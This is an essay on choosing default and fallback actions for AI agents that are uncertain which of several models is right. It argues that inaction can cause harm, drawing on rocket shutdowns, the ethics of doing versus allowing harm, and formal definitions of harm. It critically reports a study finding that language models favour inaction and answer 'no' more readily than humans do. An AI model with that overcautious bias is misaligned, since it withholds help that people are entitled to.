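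In 1988, the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped the assumption that a project stays frozen while nobody works on it. His projects are "restless", meaning that "they can change state while passive" (*A verification theorem for threshold-indexability of real-state discounted restless bandits*, 2019). Each project has one set of transition probabilities for when someone works on it and another for when nobody does.

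Whittle also proposed a way to score restless projects. Suppose an amount λ is subtracted from the decision maker's reward each time she works on a project. The Whittle index of a project in a given state is the value of λ at which working on it and leaving it alone are equally good, so it measures how much working on the project is worth in that state.

Machine maintenance is a common application, and a small example shows how drift enters the index. A machine earns 10 on each day that it works. If nobody attends to it, a working machine has a 10% chance of being broken the next day, and a broken one stays broken. A mechanic's visit guarantees that the machine works the next day. If the owner wants the highest average daily profit:

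- A visit to a broken machine is worth up to 100, because it buys ten working days on average.
- A visit to a working machine is worth up to 1, because it removes a 10% chance of losing a day's earnings.

A visit to a working machine is worth 1 only because working machines can break down on their own. An owner who leaves one alone loses 1 on average, even though nothing is wrong with the machine today.

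Suppose that a visit costs 1 and an agent has two plausible models, one with a breakdown risk of 2% and the other with a risk of 30%. A visit to a working machine is worth 0.2 under the first model and 3 under the second. If the agent's default is a no-op, it makes no preventive visits, because they are worth less than they cost under the low-risk model. If its default is a daily visit, it keeps visiting, because the visits are worth more than they cost under the high-risk model. The default therefore determines whether the machine gets preventive visits, even though both models predict that it will eventually break without them.

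The restless bandit model treats leaving a project alone as one of two actions, with its own consequences and value. But the model doesn't offer an easy way to avoid choosing a default. Whittle assumed known probabilities and projects that change independently of each other. Even under these assumptions, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) notes, choosing projects by their index is generally not optimal. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, which means that researchers know of no efficient method that solves every case.

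### A car that is already moving

A cleaning robot can usually stop without harming anything, but Lindner and colleagues warn that inaction can be disastrous in any task that needs continuous control, such as driving on a highway.

The time available to act can be very short. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) enters a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre. If its wheels stay straight, it drifts sideways relative to the lane by about 0.45 metres after one second and 1.8 metres after two. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 1.4 seconds.

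Measuring from an earlier moment doesn't solve the problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving when the agent's task begins. Under both the initial and stepwise inaction baselines, nobody would then be steering the car.

When doing nothing would probably lead to a car crash, the no-op is a bad baseline for judging other actions as well as a bad fallback. Most manoeuvres are better than a probable crash, so a rule that allows any action all the models rate above the no-op might allow even swerving onto the hard shoulder at full speed.

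### When a protective shutdown loses the mission

A shutdown meant to protect the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed it on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby. Both ran a routine that aligned their instruments before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had kept the routine from Ariane 4, where it ran for about 40 seconds into the flight. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the routine produced a number too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit format.

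If a unit had any such error, the specification required it to report the error, save a record and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

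The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that, after the error, "it was the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal." Both units were healthy, and the Board said that they could have continued to send their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. The engineers had designed the shutdown for random hardware faults, when the other unit is probably still working. But both units ran the same software, so they had the same fault at almost the same time. On the launch pad, the same shutdown would have caused a delay, but in flight restarting was impossible because a unit cannot easily recalculate the attitude of a moving rocket.

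Stopping was less harmful for the NEAR spacecraft, which tried to match speeds with the asteroid Eros in December 1998. Its software aborted a 15-minute engine burn within a fraction of a second because the normal jolt of ignition exceeded a safety limit on sideways acceleration. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) concluded that the limit was too low. It was 0.10 metres per second squared, and the jolt was probably more than 0.15. Radio signals took almost 21 minutes to travel between the spacecraft and Earth, so nobody could have intervened during the burn. NEAR flew past Eros three days later. It could try again because a spacecraft coasting around the Sun can wait, and a second burn in January put it on course to arrive 13 months late.

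The abort procedure was also faulty. Its script lacked a command, and the spacecraft began to turn in unplanned ways. It was out of contact for 27 hours and used 29 kg of fuel. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board could not fully explain why the trouble lasted so long. Fallbacks rarely run, so mistakes in them can go unnoticed until a fallback is needed.

The Japanese probe Akatsuki is a weaker example, because continuing might also have failed. In December 2010 it switched to safe mode 158 seconds into the burn that should have put it into orbit around Venus, and it missed the planet. Nakamura, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2017), in *Return to Venus of the Japanese Venus Climate Orbiter AKATSUKI*, attribute the disturbance that triggered safe mode to a blocked valve, which had already caused the engine to overheat and break.

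### The same problem in voting

Political theorists have studied unanimity rules in which people, rather than models, hold the vetoes. Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, imagined five people in a railway carriage who must decide whether to allow smoking. Under majority rule, three votes settle the matter whatever the existing rule is. Under unanimity, the same passengers with the same wishes can get different results depending on the existing rule, because one smoker can block a ban if smoking is already allowed, and one non-smoker can block permission if it is forbidden.

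A unanimity rule can have a default other than existing policy. *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) describes a scheme by the economist Knut Wicksell in which public spending needs unanimous support to continue as well as to grow. One dissenter can therefore end a programme, whereas under a rule that preserves existing policy she can only block changes to it.

Rae argues that no such scheme can give everyone a right of consent. Exactly one possible outcome of a decision has to happen, so when people disagree, somebody must live with an outcome she did not accept. He quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". Private harm under an unchanging policy is central to his case, since a veto protects people from new laws but not from a status quo that is getting worse. If a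 factory starts to pour smoke over its neighbours, the law hasn't changed but the neighbours are worse off, and under unanimity the factory's owner can veto a remedy.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock take the opposite view in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argue that unanimity reduces to zero the net costs that people impose on each other. If the smoke does real harm, the neighbours should be willing to pay the factory enough to install a filter, and everyone can agree to that. This argument leaves out the cost of organising the deal. Rae rejects their analysis, and drift adds a practical difficulty because the smoke continues while the parties negotiate.

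An agent can sometimes remove a veto by changing its proposed action. In the tank case, it has 8 minutes to find a suitable change, such as opening the valve only partway or opening it after someone has put sandbags downstream. If the pessimistic models predict no damage from the revised action, they no longer block it.

The comparison is limited because models are competing descriptions of one world, whereas Barry's smokers are people who want different things. A smoker's veto protects that person's interests, while a model's veto guards against the harm an action would do if that model were correct. In Rae's example, somebody also gains from the deteriorating status quo. Nobody gains when the tank overflows, and it can overflow even if that outcome is not preferable under any model.

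### The safe set of a default

If a no-op can cause harm, a designer needs to know when it is safe to rely on one. The safe set of a default is the set of states from which following that default avoids unacceptable harm under every plausible model. For a default $d$,

$$S_d = \{\, s : \text{following } d \text{ from } s \text{ avoids harm under every plausible model} \,\}.$$

If the models give probabilities, the designer can require that the chance of harm stay below a set limit.

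A state can be outside this set even though the agent could easily keep it safe by other means. Viability theory is a branch of mathematics that studies whether a system can stay within given limits. Its central concept, the viability kernel, contains every state from which at least one way of controlling the system keeps it within those limits for ever. The safe set is stricter because the system must stay within the limits under a control chosen in advance.

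If we count only overflow as harm for now, every level up to 100 litres is in the viability kernel, because the open valve lets water out twice as fast as it comes in and a controller can open it to prevent overflow. With the valve closed, even an empty tank overflows after 20 minutes, so the safe set of the no-op is empty. A tank at 60 litres is therefore safe if the controller may open the valve, but will overflow if it may not.

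Harm that comes later complicates the choice of a default action, because a policy that is safe under one model may be harmful under another. A cautious agent needs a single policy that is safe under all its models, and there may not be one, even if each model has a safe policy of its own.

Most defaults only have to work for a limited time. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the gate blocks the agent, and an operator takes ten minutes to reach the tank. Fifty litres flow in during that time, so the no-op is safe if the tank holds no more than 50 litres when the alarm sounds. If the models disagree about the inflow, with estimates from 4 to 8 litres a minute, the safe set has to allow for the highest estimate, and the limit falls to 20 litres.

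The agent therefore needs a check in addition to the ordinary gate. Before it takes an action $a$ in state $s$, it should confirm that

$$T_m(s, a) \in S_d \quad \text{for every plausible model } m,$$

where $T_m(s, a)$ is the next state that model $m$ predicts. The agent has to apply the check to waiting too. As long as it starts inside the safe set and each step keeps it there, it can fall back on its default whenever the models disagree.

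The check matters most before any disagreement arises. Suppose the inflow is 5 litres a minute, the tank is at 45 litres and every model approves of opening the valve. The agent waits because there seems to be no hurry. Three minutes later the level is 60 litres, and a report arrives that people are working in the channel downstream. The models now disagree about opening the valve, and the operator can't get there in time. An ordinary gate would have allowed each minute of waiting, because no single minute caused an overflow.

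With the extra check, the agent could have waited one minute, until the level reached 50 litres. Another minute would have taken the tank to 55 litres, outside the safe set, so the agent would have opened the valve while its models still agreed. When the report arrived two minutes later, the tank would have been at 40 litres. The agent could then have closed the valve and waited for the operator, who would have arrived with two minutes to spare.

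To stay safe this way, the agent has to keep half of the tank empty, or four-fifths of it if the inflow is uncertain. Even then, if the true inflow is higher than any of the models predicts, the tank can overflow from a level that the agent treated as safe. But the check is easier than searching for the best policy, because the designer only has to project one fixed default forward under each model.

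The no-op may have no useful safe set, as on a highway or in a tank that no operator can reach. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could then design a policy known to be safe, but they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Changing the environment is sometimes easier. For example, an overflow pipe that leads to a safe drain would make the no-op acceptable however full the tank is.

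## Omission, commission and responsibility for harm from inaction

If the agent in the tank case keeps the valve closed and the tank overflows, someone is responsible for the damage. Many people would judge this flood more leniently than one the agent caused by opening the valve. If they are right, designers have a reason to choose a no-op as the default action even when they expect it to lead to a bad outcome.

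Philosophers discuss this as the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Woollard's article on driverless cars, *The New Trolley Problem*, illustrates it with two cases. In both, a snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past in time only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor, who is trapped. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but he would then reach hospital too late. Intuitively, it is wrong for Bob to push the boulder, but permissible for him to drive on and let Victor die.

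The argument for excusing a harmful no-op relies on three claims:

1. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm.
2. An agent that sends no command only allows what follows.
3. The people who built and installed the agent share its excuse.

### Why doing harm might be worse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several defences of the first claim. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn argue that a right against interference is generally stronger than a right to be helped. Quinn argues that if others could injure you whenever they gained more than you lost, your body would in effect belong to the community. Woollard adds that ownership requires protection both from other people's interference and from their demands for help. My laptop isn't really mine if anyone may use it, or if I have to type strangers' work on it whenever this helps them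 more than it burdens me. People therefore need a rule against doing harm and a permission to allow some harm.

James Rachels challenged the first claim with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones is no better than Smith. Quinn can agree, because he thinks the distinction concerns how much justification the behaviour needs. Allowing harm needs less than doing harm, but someone who allows harm with no justification may be just as much to blame as someone who does it. The agent in the tank case has a possible justification, the risk of damage downstream. If all its models predicted that the water would drain away harmlessly, the fact that it only allowed the flood would do little to excuse the agent.

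### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, ask what happens if people apply the first claim to all the consequences of what they do. A shopper driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them conceive a child at a different moment, so a different child is born. That child will affect many other people, causing some fatal accidents and preventing others. The shopper can't foresee any of this and has no reason to expect more harm than benefit.

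Suppose a trip will eventually cause $n$ deaths and prevent $n$ others. If a death that the driver causes counts $w$ times as much as a life that she saves, with $w > 1$, these remote effects are worth

$$n - wn = -(w - 1)n.$$

If she stays at home, just as many people may die, but she only allows those deaths, so they don't get the extra weight. With a large $n$, the penalty for going out exceeds any benefit from the groceries, so she should do as little as possible.

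MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to question the usual asymmetries between doing and allowing harm, and between harming and benefiting. They think the most promising way out is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, which they admit is extremely demanding. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh has a less drastic reply. She argues that the special objection to doing harm applies only when behaviour raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. As far as anyone can tell, a trip to the shop doesn't raise that risk.

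That reply is less useful to an agent that acts only when all its models agree. With enough plausible models, at least one may predict that an ordinary action will hurt someone, which blocks the action. If the gate counts only harms that the agent does, harms from inaction can't block the no-op. The agent can then end up almost as inactive as MacAskill and Mogensen's driver, but because its models make definite predictions that conflict, whereas the driver has no predictions.

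### When a no-op counts as doing harm

People can do harm by keeping still, but the second claim treats sending no command as allowing harm. In a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, and she will suffocate unless you move. MacAskill and Mogensen think staying there would not merely allow harm, because you couldn't justify it even if keeping still somehow saved five other people.

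One test for whether an agent did harm or only allowed it is whether the harm would have happened in the agent's absence. If nobody else would have been controlling the tank, it would have overflowed anyway, so the agent allowed the flood. If the agent replaced a competent operator, the flood would not have happened without the agent, so by this test the agent did the harm. The Stanford entry gives a counterexample with the same structure, in which a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king only let him die. Replacing someone who would have helped is therefore not enough to turn an omission into an act.

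Bennett proposed another test, which counts the ways the agent could have behaved. If most of those ways would have avoided the harm, the agent is "positively relevant" to it, which is roughly what other writers call "doing" harm. Suppose the tank's outflow is proportional to how far the valve is open, and a half-open valve lets out 5 litres a minute, which matches the inflow.

- If the agent can choose any setting from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, six of the 11 settings prevent an overflow. Keeping the valve closed then counts as doing harm.
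- If it can choose only closed, a quarter open or fully open, two of the three settings lead to an overflow. Keeping the valve closed then counts as allowing harm.

The flood is the same in both cases, and only the available commands differ. Bennett concluded that the distinction has no moral importance in itself. His test would be a poor basis for assigning blame to software, because a designer could change the result by adding or removing settings.

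Failing to prevent harm from one's own earlier action is a separate case. In an example in the Stanford entry, a woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning, and a man will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she lets her earlier act become a killing. Jason Hanna argues that her silence falls between doing and allowing harm. She must warn the man even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning, but she may not drive over an innocent person, even to warn five people who are about to drink the tea.

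An agent that cancels a passenger's flight and then stops has a stronger duty to repair that harm than to help a stranded stranger, but there are still limits on what it may do to other people to repair it. This supports having a unanimity gate consider repairs first, while letting any model veto them.

### The designer's part in an omission

The third claim extends the agent's excuse for inaction to its designers. Woollard's article gives a reason to doubt this. A human driver who has to rescue someone must do something extra, perhaps at the risk of her life. But programmers already have to decide how a driverless car will respond to an emergency, and programming it to intervene doesn't in itself demand more of them than programming it not to.

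Woollard discusses a case from Geoff Keeling in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake, in which case the crowd dies, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. Keeling says that requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding. Woollard asks who would bear the demand if the car is empty, since the car has no life of its own to protect and the programmers are not at the scene. She leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible, which is a question about his rights.

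Intervention can still be too much to ask. It may be technically difficult, or it may expose the programmers to liability because people disagree about whether it is permissible. Any passengers in the car also have a claim not to be endangered for the sake of others. But a designer would have to give specific reasons like these in each case, whereas the permission to allow harm excuses a human bystander in most situations.

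The rule against doing harm carries over to software much better. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital along a road where a pedestrian is trapped. The car has to stop, even though the passenger will then die. The pedestrian's claim not to be run over doesn't depend on a human driving. Frances Kamm, whose work the Stanford entry summarises, similarly distinguishes reasons based on the victim's moral status, which apply to machines too, from reasons based on the agent's personal point of view, which may not.

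A designer could reply that the machine improves everyone's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this reply using another of Kamm's examples, in which a town can buy an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian if this is necessary to save a greater number of patients inside. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be impermissible for the town to use it. People who disagree will think the improved chances are enough to justify using it, but on either view the town has to defend the rule it chose.

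Together, these arguments imply that an agent has most of the usual reasons against doing harm and a weaker excuse for allowing it. In the tank case, the designer needs a strong justification for letting the agent release water onto people downstream. She also needs one for letting the tank overflow, because she chose what the agent would do when its models disagreed.

### Taking on a task and withdrawing protection

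An agent that stops work may remove protection that others rely on. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses a person who leaps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a net underneath and leaves to help elsewhere, and the victim's enemy then pulls the net away. This looks like killing, even though the enemy only removes an obstacle between the victim and the ground. By contrast, a doctor who disconnects a patient from a respirator to save five others seems to let that patient die.

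McMahan's test looks at who provided the protection and what keeps it going. Withdrawing it counts as merely allowing harm if the person provided it himself and it either needs more from him or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, withdrawing it counts as doing harm. Applied to software, the test separates two agents that would look alike at the moment of failure:

- One agent watches a server overnight and quits at 3 a.m. It supplied the monitoring, which needed its continued effort, so it allows the crash that follows.
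- Another agent deletes an alarm script written by an engineer, to free some memory, and later quits. The script would have kept running without any help, so the agent does harm by removing it.

Neither agent sends a command when the server crashes. An investigator who checks only the last few minutes of the log would call both failures omissions.

Some philosophers treat removing protection as a third category, distinct from doing harm and allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm. They hold that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it.

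Even when quitting only allows harm, it can break a duty that the agent's owner took on with the job. A neighbour who promises to water your plants and forgets has only failed to act, but you have a complaint against her that you don't have against a passer-by. A firm that offers overnight monitoring has made a similar promise. Its duty need not require the agent to carry on when the agent's models disagree, which could be reckless, but the firm should at least make sure that somebody finds out when the monitoring stops.

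### Liability for failing to act

Common-law countries such as England and the United States start from a similar distinction. They impose no general duty to rescue, so a stranger who watches someone drown is usually not liable. The main exceptions are people who created the danger, people with a special relationship to the victim, such as parents, and people who have taken on a responsibility. Under the American rule on negligent undertakings, someone who begins to protect another person and does so carelessly can be liable if the carelessness increases the risk or if the victim relied on the protection.

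Suppose a landlord installs the tank agent, tells the shopkeeper below that it will prevent floods, and dismisses the night attendant. The shopkeeper then leaves her stock on the floor. If the agent defaults to a no-op and the tank overflows, the landlord can't simply plead that he had no duty to rescue the stock, because he removed a safeguard and she relied on his assurance. She would still have to show that he was careless, for example in never asking what the agent does when its models disagree.

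Product liability depends less on whether anyone acted. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider its failure to do so when deciding whether it is defective. A flood controller that does nothing during a flood could well be found defective.

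### Measuring harm against a default

So far, harm has meant damage such as a flood. An agent needs a more exact definition to calculate harm, and two of the leading proposals require a default.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action $\bar a$. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm done by action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

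$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\}.$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome that the default could have produced, $P$ is its probability given what actually happened, and $U$ is the utility of the person affected. The formula counts only cases in which the default would have been better, and a matching formula for benefit counts cases in which the default would have been worse. An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the default's.

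Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at survival can't choose between them. With no treatment as the default:

| | Survive | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
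| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 because it kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment. The definition therefore captures a reason to prefer treatment 1. But it also assigns zero harm to giving no treatment, although half the patients then die. If treatment 2 is the only one available, a threshold gate that rejects any action with an expected harm above 0.05 will block it, and 50 patients in every 100 will die instead of 20.

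The choice of default can also change how a single action is judged. In the earlier tank example, an overflow would cause £10,000 of damage, while opening the valve would cause £3,000 of damage downstream. The human operator whom the agent replaced would have put out sandbags before opening the valve, which would have kept the damage to £500.

| What the agent does | Compared with a no-op | Compared with the operator |
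|---|---|---|
| Opens the valve (£3,000 damage) | benefit of £7,000 | harm of £2,500 |
| Keeps it closed (£10,000 damage) | neither | harm of £9,500 |

The same act of opening the valve is a benefit by one standard and a harm by the other. If the standard is the no-op, doing nothing can never be harmful, just as it has no impact under the stepwise inaction baseline. Richens and colleagues allow defaults other than inaction. They suggest comparing a drug with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice.

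Inaction is arguably a good default in some cases. Richens and colleagues describe an assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An agent that penalizes all variation in her returns never makes the clever trade, and it will cut or cancel the investment to reduce a risk that Alice chose to take. An agent that measures harm against leaving the investment alone never reduces her expected return. It doesn't count ordinary market losses as harm it caused, and Alice probably wouldn't want it to. She hired it to improve on her investment, whereas the landlord installed the tank agent to stop floods.

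In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event causes harm if it causes someone's utility to fall below that default. Their account of causation is contrastive, meaning that one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Inaction can be a cause, so the causal analysis gives a no-op no special treatment. Judgements about what people are owed are made in choosing the default utility, and Beckers and colleagues regard room for disagreement about that choice as a strength of their definition.

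In one example, a driverless car on a highway will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but Bob, the driver of the driverless car, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. This helped Bob compared with doing nothing, which would have left both drivers with much worse injuries. But Bob says he could have steered round the stationary car if his car had alerted him. If he is right about his own driving, steering into the fence harmed him compared with alerting him.

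The two teams disagree about the choice of default, and Richens and colleagues also argue that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. Both approaches are harder to apply when an agent has several plausible models, because each model may predict a different result for the default. An action can then count as harmful under one model and harmless under another, even when both predict the same result for the action itself.

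### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect unjustified attachment to the status quo. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, she should explain why the present level is the best one. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect bias.

The agent's behaviour can depend on whether the valve starts open or closed. In the earlier version of the tank case where the pessimistic models predicted £50,000 of damage downstream, those models vetoed opening a closed valve. If the valve starts open, the optimistic models veto closing it, because they predict that this would cause a needless flood. Under a comparative gate whose default is to leave the valve alone, the agent therefore keeps the valve as it finds it. This exposes the shopkeeper to the risk if the valve starts closed, and the people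 downstream if it starts open.

One reply is that the agent keeps the present position only because its models don't agree to change it. It has no belief that the position is best, so the test has nothing to expose. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the costs and risks of a change can be good reasons against it. These replies work if an engineer left the valve closed because people were working downstream, or if those people made plans assuming it would stay closed. But if the valve is closed only because its spring pushed it there, the replies don't work, and the designer has no reason to protect the starting position.

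### How people and language models judge inaction

Experiments show that judgements of harm depend partly on the point of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safe programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Describing the lives saved invites a comparison with everyone dying, while describing the deaths invites a comparison with everyone living.

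Some critics conclude that a general dislike of losses explains the intuition that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Kamm replies with a case in which everyone stands to lose. A driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives, and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. It still seems wrong to run that person over.

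Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral appraisal of an act also affects whether they describe it as doing or allowing. A jury that already thinks a flood was inexcusable may therefore be more likely to say that the agent caused it, and calling a no-op an omission in the manual gives the designer little protection.

People may also expect different things of robots. In a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, participants considered a runaway train with four miners on board. A repairman or a repair robot could divert it, which would save the four but kill another miner. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the repairman to, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing. If that pattern is general, a designer who chooses inaction because people forgive it in humans may find that they forgive it less in robots.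 But judgements about a hypothetical dilemma are weak evidence of how people would react to a real disaster, such as a flood.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that the language models they tested favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than human participants did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I open the valve?" and "Should I leave the valve closed?" The researchers also compared models with and without fine-tuning, and the results suggested that the biases came from training the models as chatbots. The tests predate the current generation of models, so a designer who wants a language model to judge proposals should check it for this bias by asking each question in both forms.

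### Developer, operator and user

Several people usually contribute to a harmful default. The developer builds the agent and its fallback, the operator deploys it in a particular setting, and the user gives it tasks. One of them may be able to choose the default while another knows what it will do, so who should choose it is a separate question from who is to blame for a particular harm, such as a flood.

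The developer is responsible for what the agent does when its models disagree, even if she never thought about it. She may not know about the tank, but she can state when the default is safe, for example only if someone can reach the site within ten minutes. She may still be responsible when somebody else makes the final decision. MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing how he will use them. Most developers foresee far less than the dealer does, and an operator who ignores a clear warning takes on much of the blame.

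The operator knows the surroundings and decides which other safeguards to keep. If he installs the agent where help takes an hour to arrive, or dismisses the attendant, the default may fail even though the software has no fault. Woollard discusses Sven Nyholm's view that when people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, it acts as a supervised partner in a joint activity, and its supervisors can be held responsible. This argument is much weaker for an operator who has a switch but can't tell when to use it because he can't see what the agent is doing.

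Users often know least about the default, and many will not know it exists. A user who asks the agent to keep the tank nearly full for tomorrow's cleaning leaves less room for an overflow, but he is hardly to blame if nobody told him that this matters. He is more to blame if he silences an alarm or hides that people are working downstream. For self-driving cars, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended that drivers should not be legally responsible for crashes, a proposal that Beckers and colleagues describe as placing the onus on the manufacturer.

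Woollard expects that society will have to settle some of these questions by convention. A driver already counts as doing what her car does, even if she freezes while it skids into a pedestrian. Nobody has quite that relationship to a driverless car, or to an agent that has just sent a no-op. Until there is a convention, a contract can state who must respond when the agent takes its default action, and how quickly.

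## Continuing a baseline policy

Most agents take over a job that a person or machine was already doing. The tank, for example, might previously have had a float switch that opened the valve when the water reached 80 litres and closed it at 40. If the agent follows that rule whenever it has no approved improvement, the rule is its baseline policy.

Unlike a no-op, a baseline policy responds to events. If the tank holds 60 litres and the valve is closed, the float switch opens the valve after 4 minutes, whereas under a no-op the tank overflows after 8. A baseline policy also differs from a fixed plan, such as opening the valve at noon for six minutes, because it has no last step, so the switch can run the tank for any length of time.

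However, a baseline may take the action the models disagree about. The switch opens the valve whether or not people are working downstream. Suppose some models predict that opening it would hurt those people, and an operator will arrive in ten minutes. The no-op avoids harm until then if the level starts at 50 litres or less. The switch avoids harm only if the level starts below 30 litres, because otherwise it opens the valve before the operator arrives. If no operator is coming, neither default is safe under every model, but the switch at least prevents the overflow that they all predict.

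### Beating the baseline under every model

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) consider a company that has data from its current strategy and a manager who won't deploy a new one without a guarantee. From the data, the agent estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state and bounds the error in each estimate. Every set of transition probabilities within those bounds is a plausible model, and Ξ is the set of all such models.

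Let $\rho(\pi, \xi)$ be the return of policy π under model ξ, which is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. If $\pi_B$ is the baseline, the agent looks for

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \big( \rho(\pi, \xi) - \rho(\pi_B, \xi) \big).$$

For a given policy, the inner part finds the model under which that policy gains least over the baseline, or loses most. The outer part picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain. Robust baseline regret is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so it measures the most the company could lose by replacing its baseline.

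The baseline gains zero over itself under every model, so the best score can't be negative. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline if the true model is in Ξ. This is Bewley's unanimity rule with the baseline as the status quo, since a policy with a positive score beats the baseline under every plausible model. Unlike a gate, which only evaluates proposals, the method searches for the best policy. If the highest score is zero, the agent can keep the baseline.

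Petrik and colleagues give an example with two models:

| | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 | Smallest gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action a1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action a2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin toss between a1 and a2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Petrik and colleagues use an example to prove that an agent restricted to policies without randomness can miss all of the guaranteed improvement. In the example, action a1 is better than the baseline only if model 1 is true, and a2 only if model 2 is true. A gate that checks each action separately would keep the baseline, but an agent that chooses between a1 and a2 by coin toss gains half a unit on average under either model.

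The guarantee covers the average over the coin toss, not each action it might select. That is harmless here because neither action does worse than the baseline under either model. But suppose a1 gained 3 under model 1 and lost 1 under model 2, and a2 did the reverse. The toss would gain 1 on average under both models, but either action would lose 1 under one of them. If the veto is meant to prevent harm and not just to raise average earnings, the agent should apply the gate again after the toss.

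### Comparing within one model or across models

A common alternative is to require that the proposal's worst return across the models be at least as high as the baseline's best:

$$\min_{\xi \in \Xi} \rho(\pi, \xi) \ge \max_{\xi \in \Xi} \rho(\pi_B, \xi).$$

Petrik and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, the baseline policy and the proposed policy both pass through a state that is worth +10 under one model and −10 under another. The proposed policy earns 1 more than the baseline along the way.

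| | Favourable model | Unfavourable model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Proposal | 11 | −9 |

The proposal is better than the baseline by 1 whichever model is true, so it passes the unanimity rule. It fails the stricter test because its value in the unfavourable case, −9, is less than the baseline's value in the favourable case, 10. The test therefore combines an environment unfavourable to the proposal with one favourable to the baseline, which neither model predicts. The baseline would also fail this test if compared with itself.

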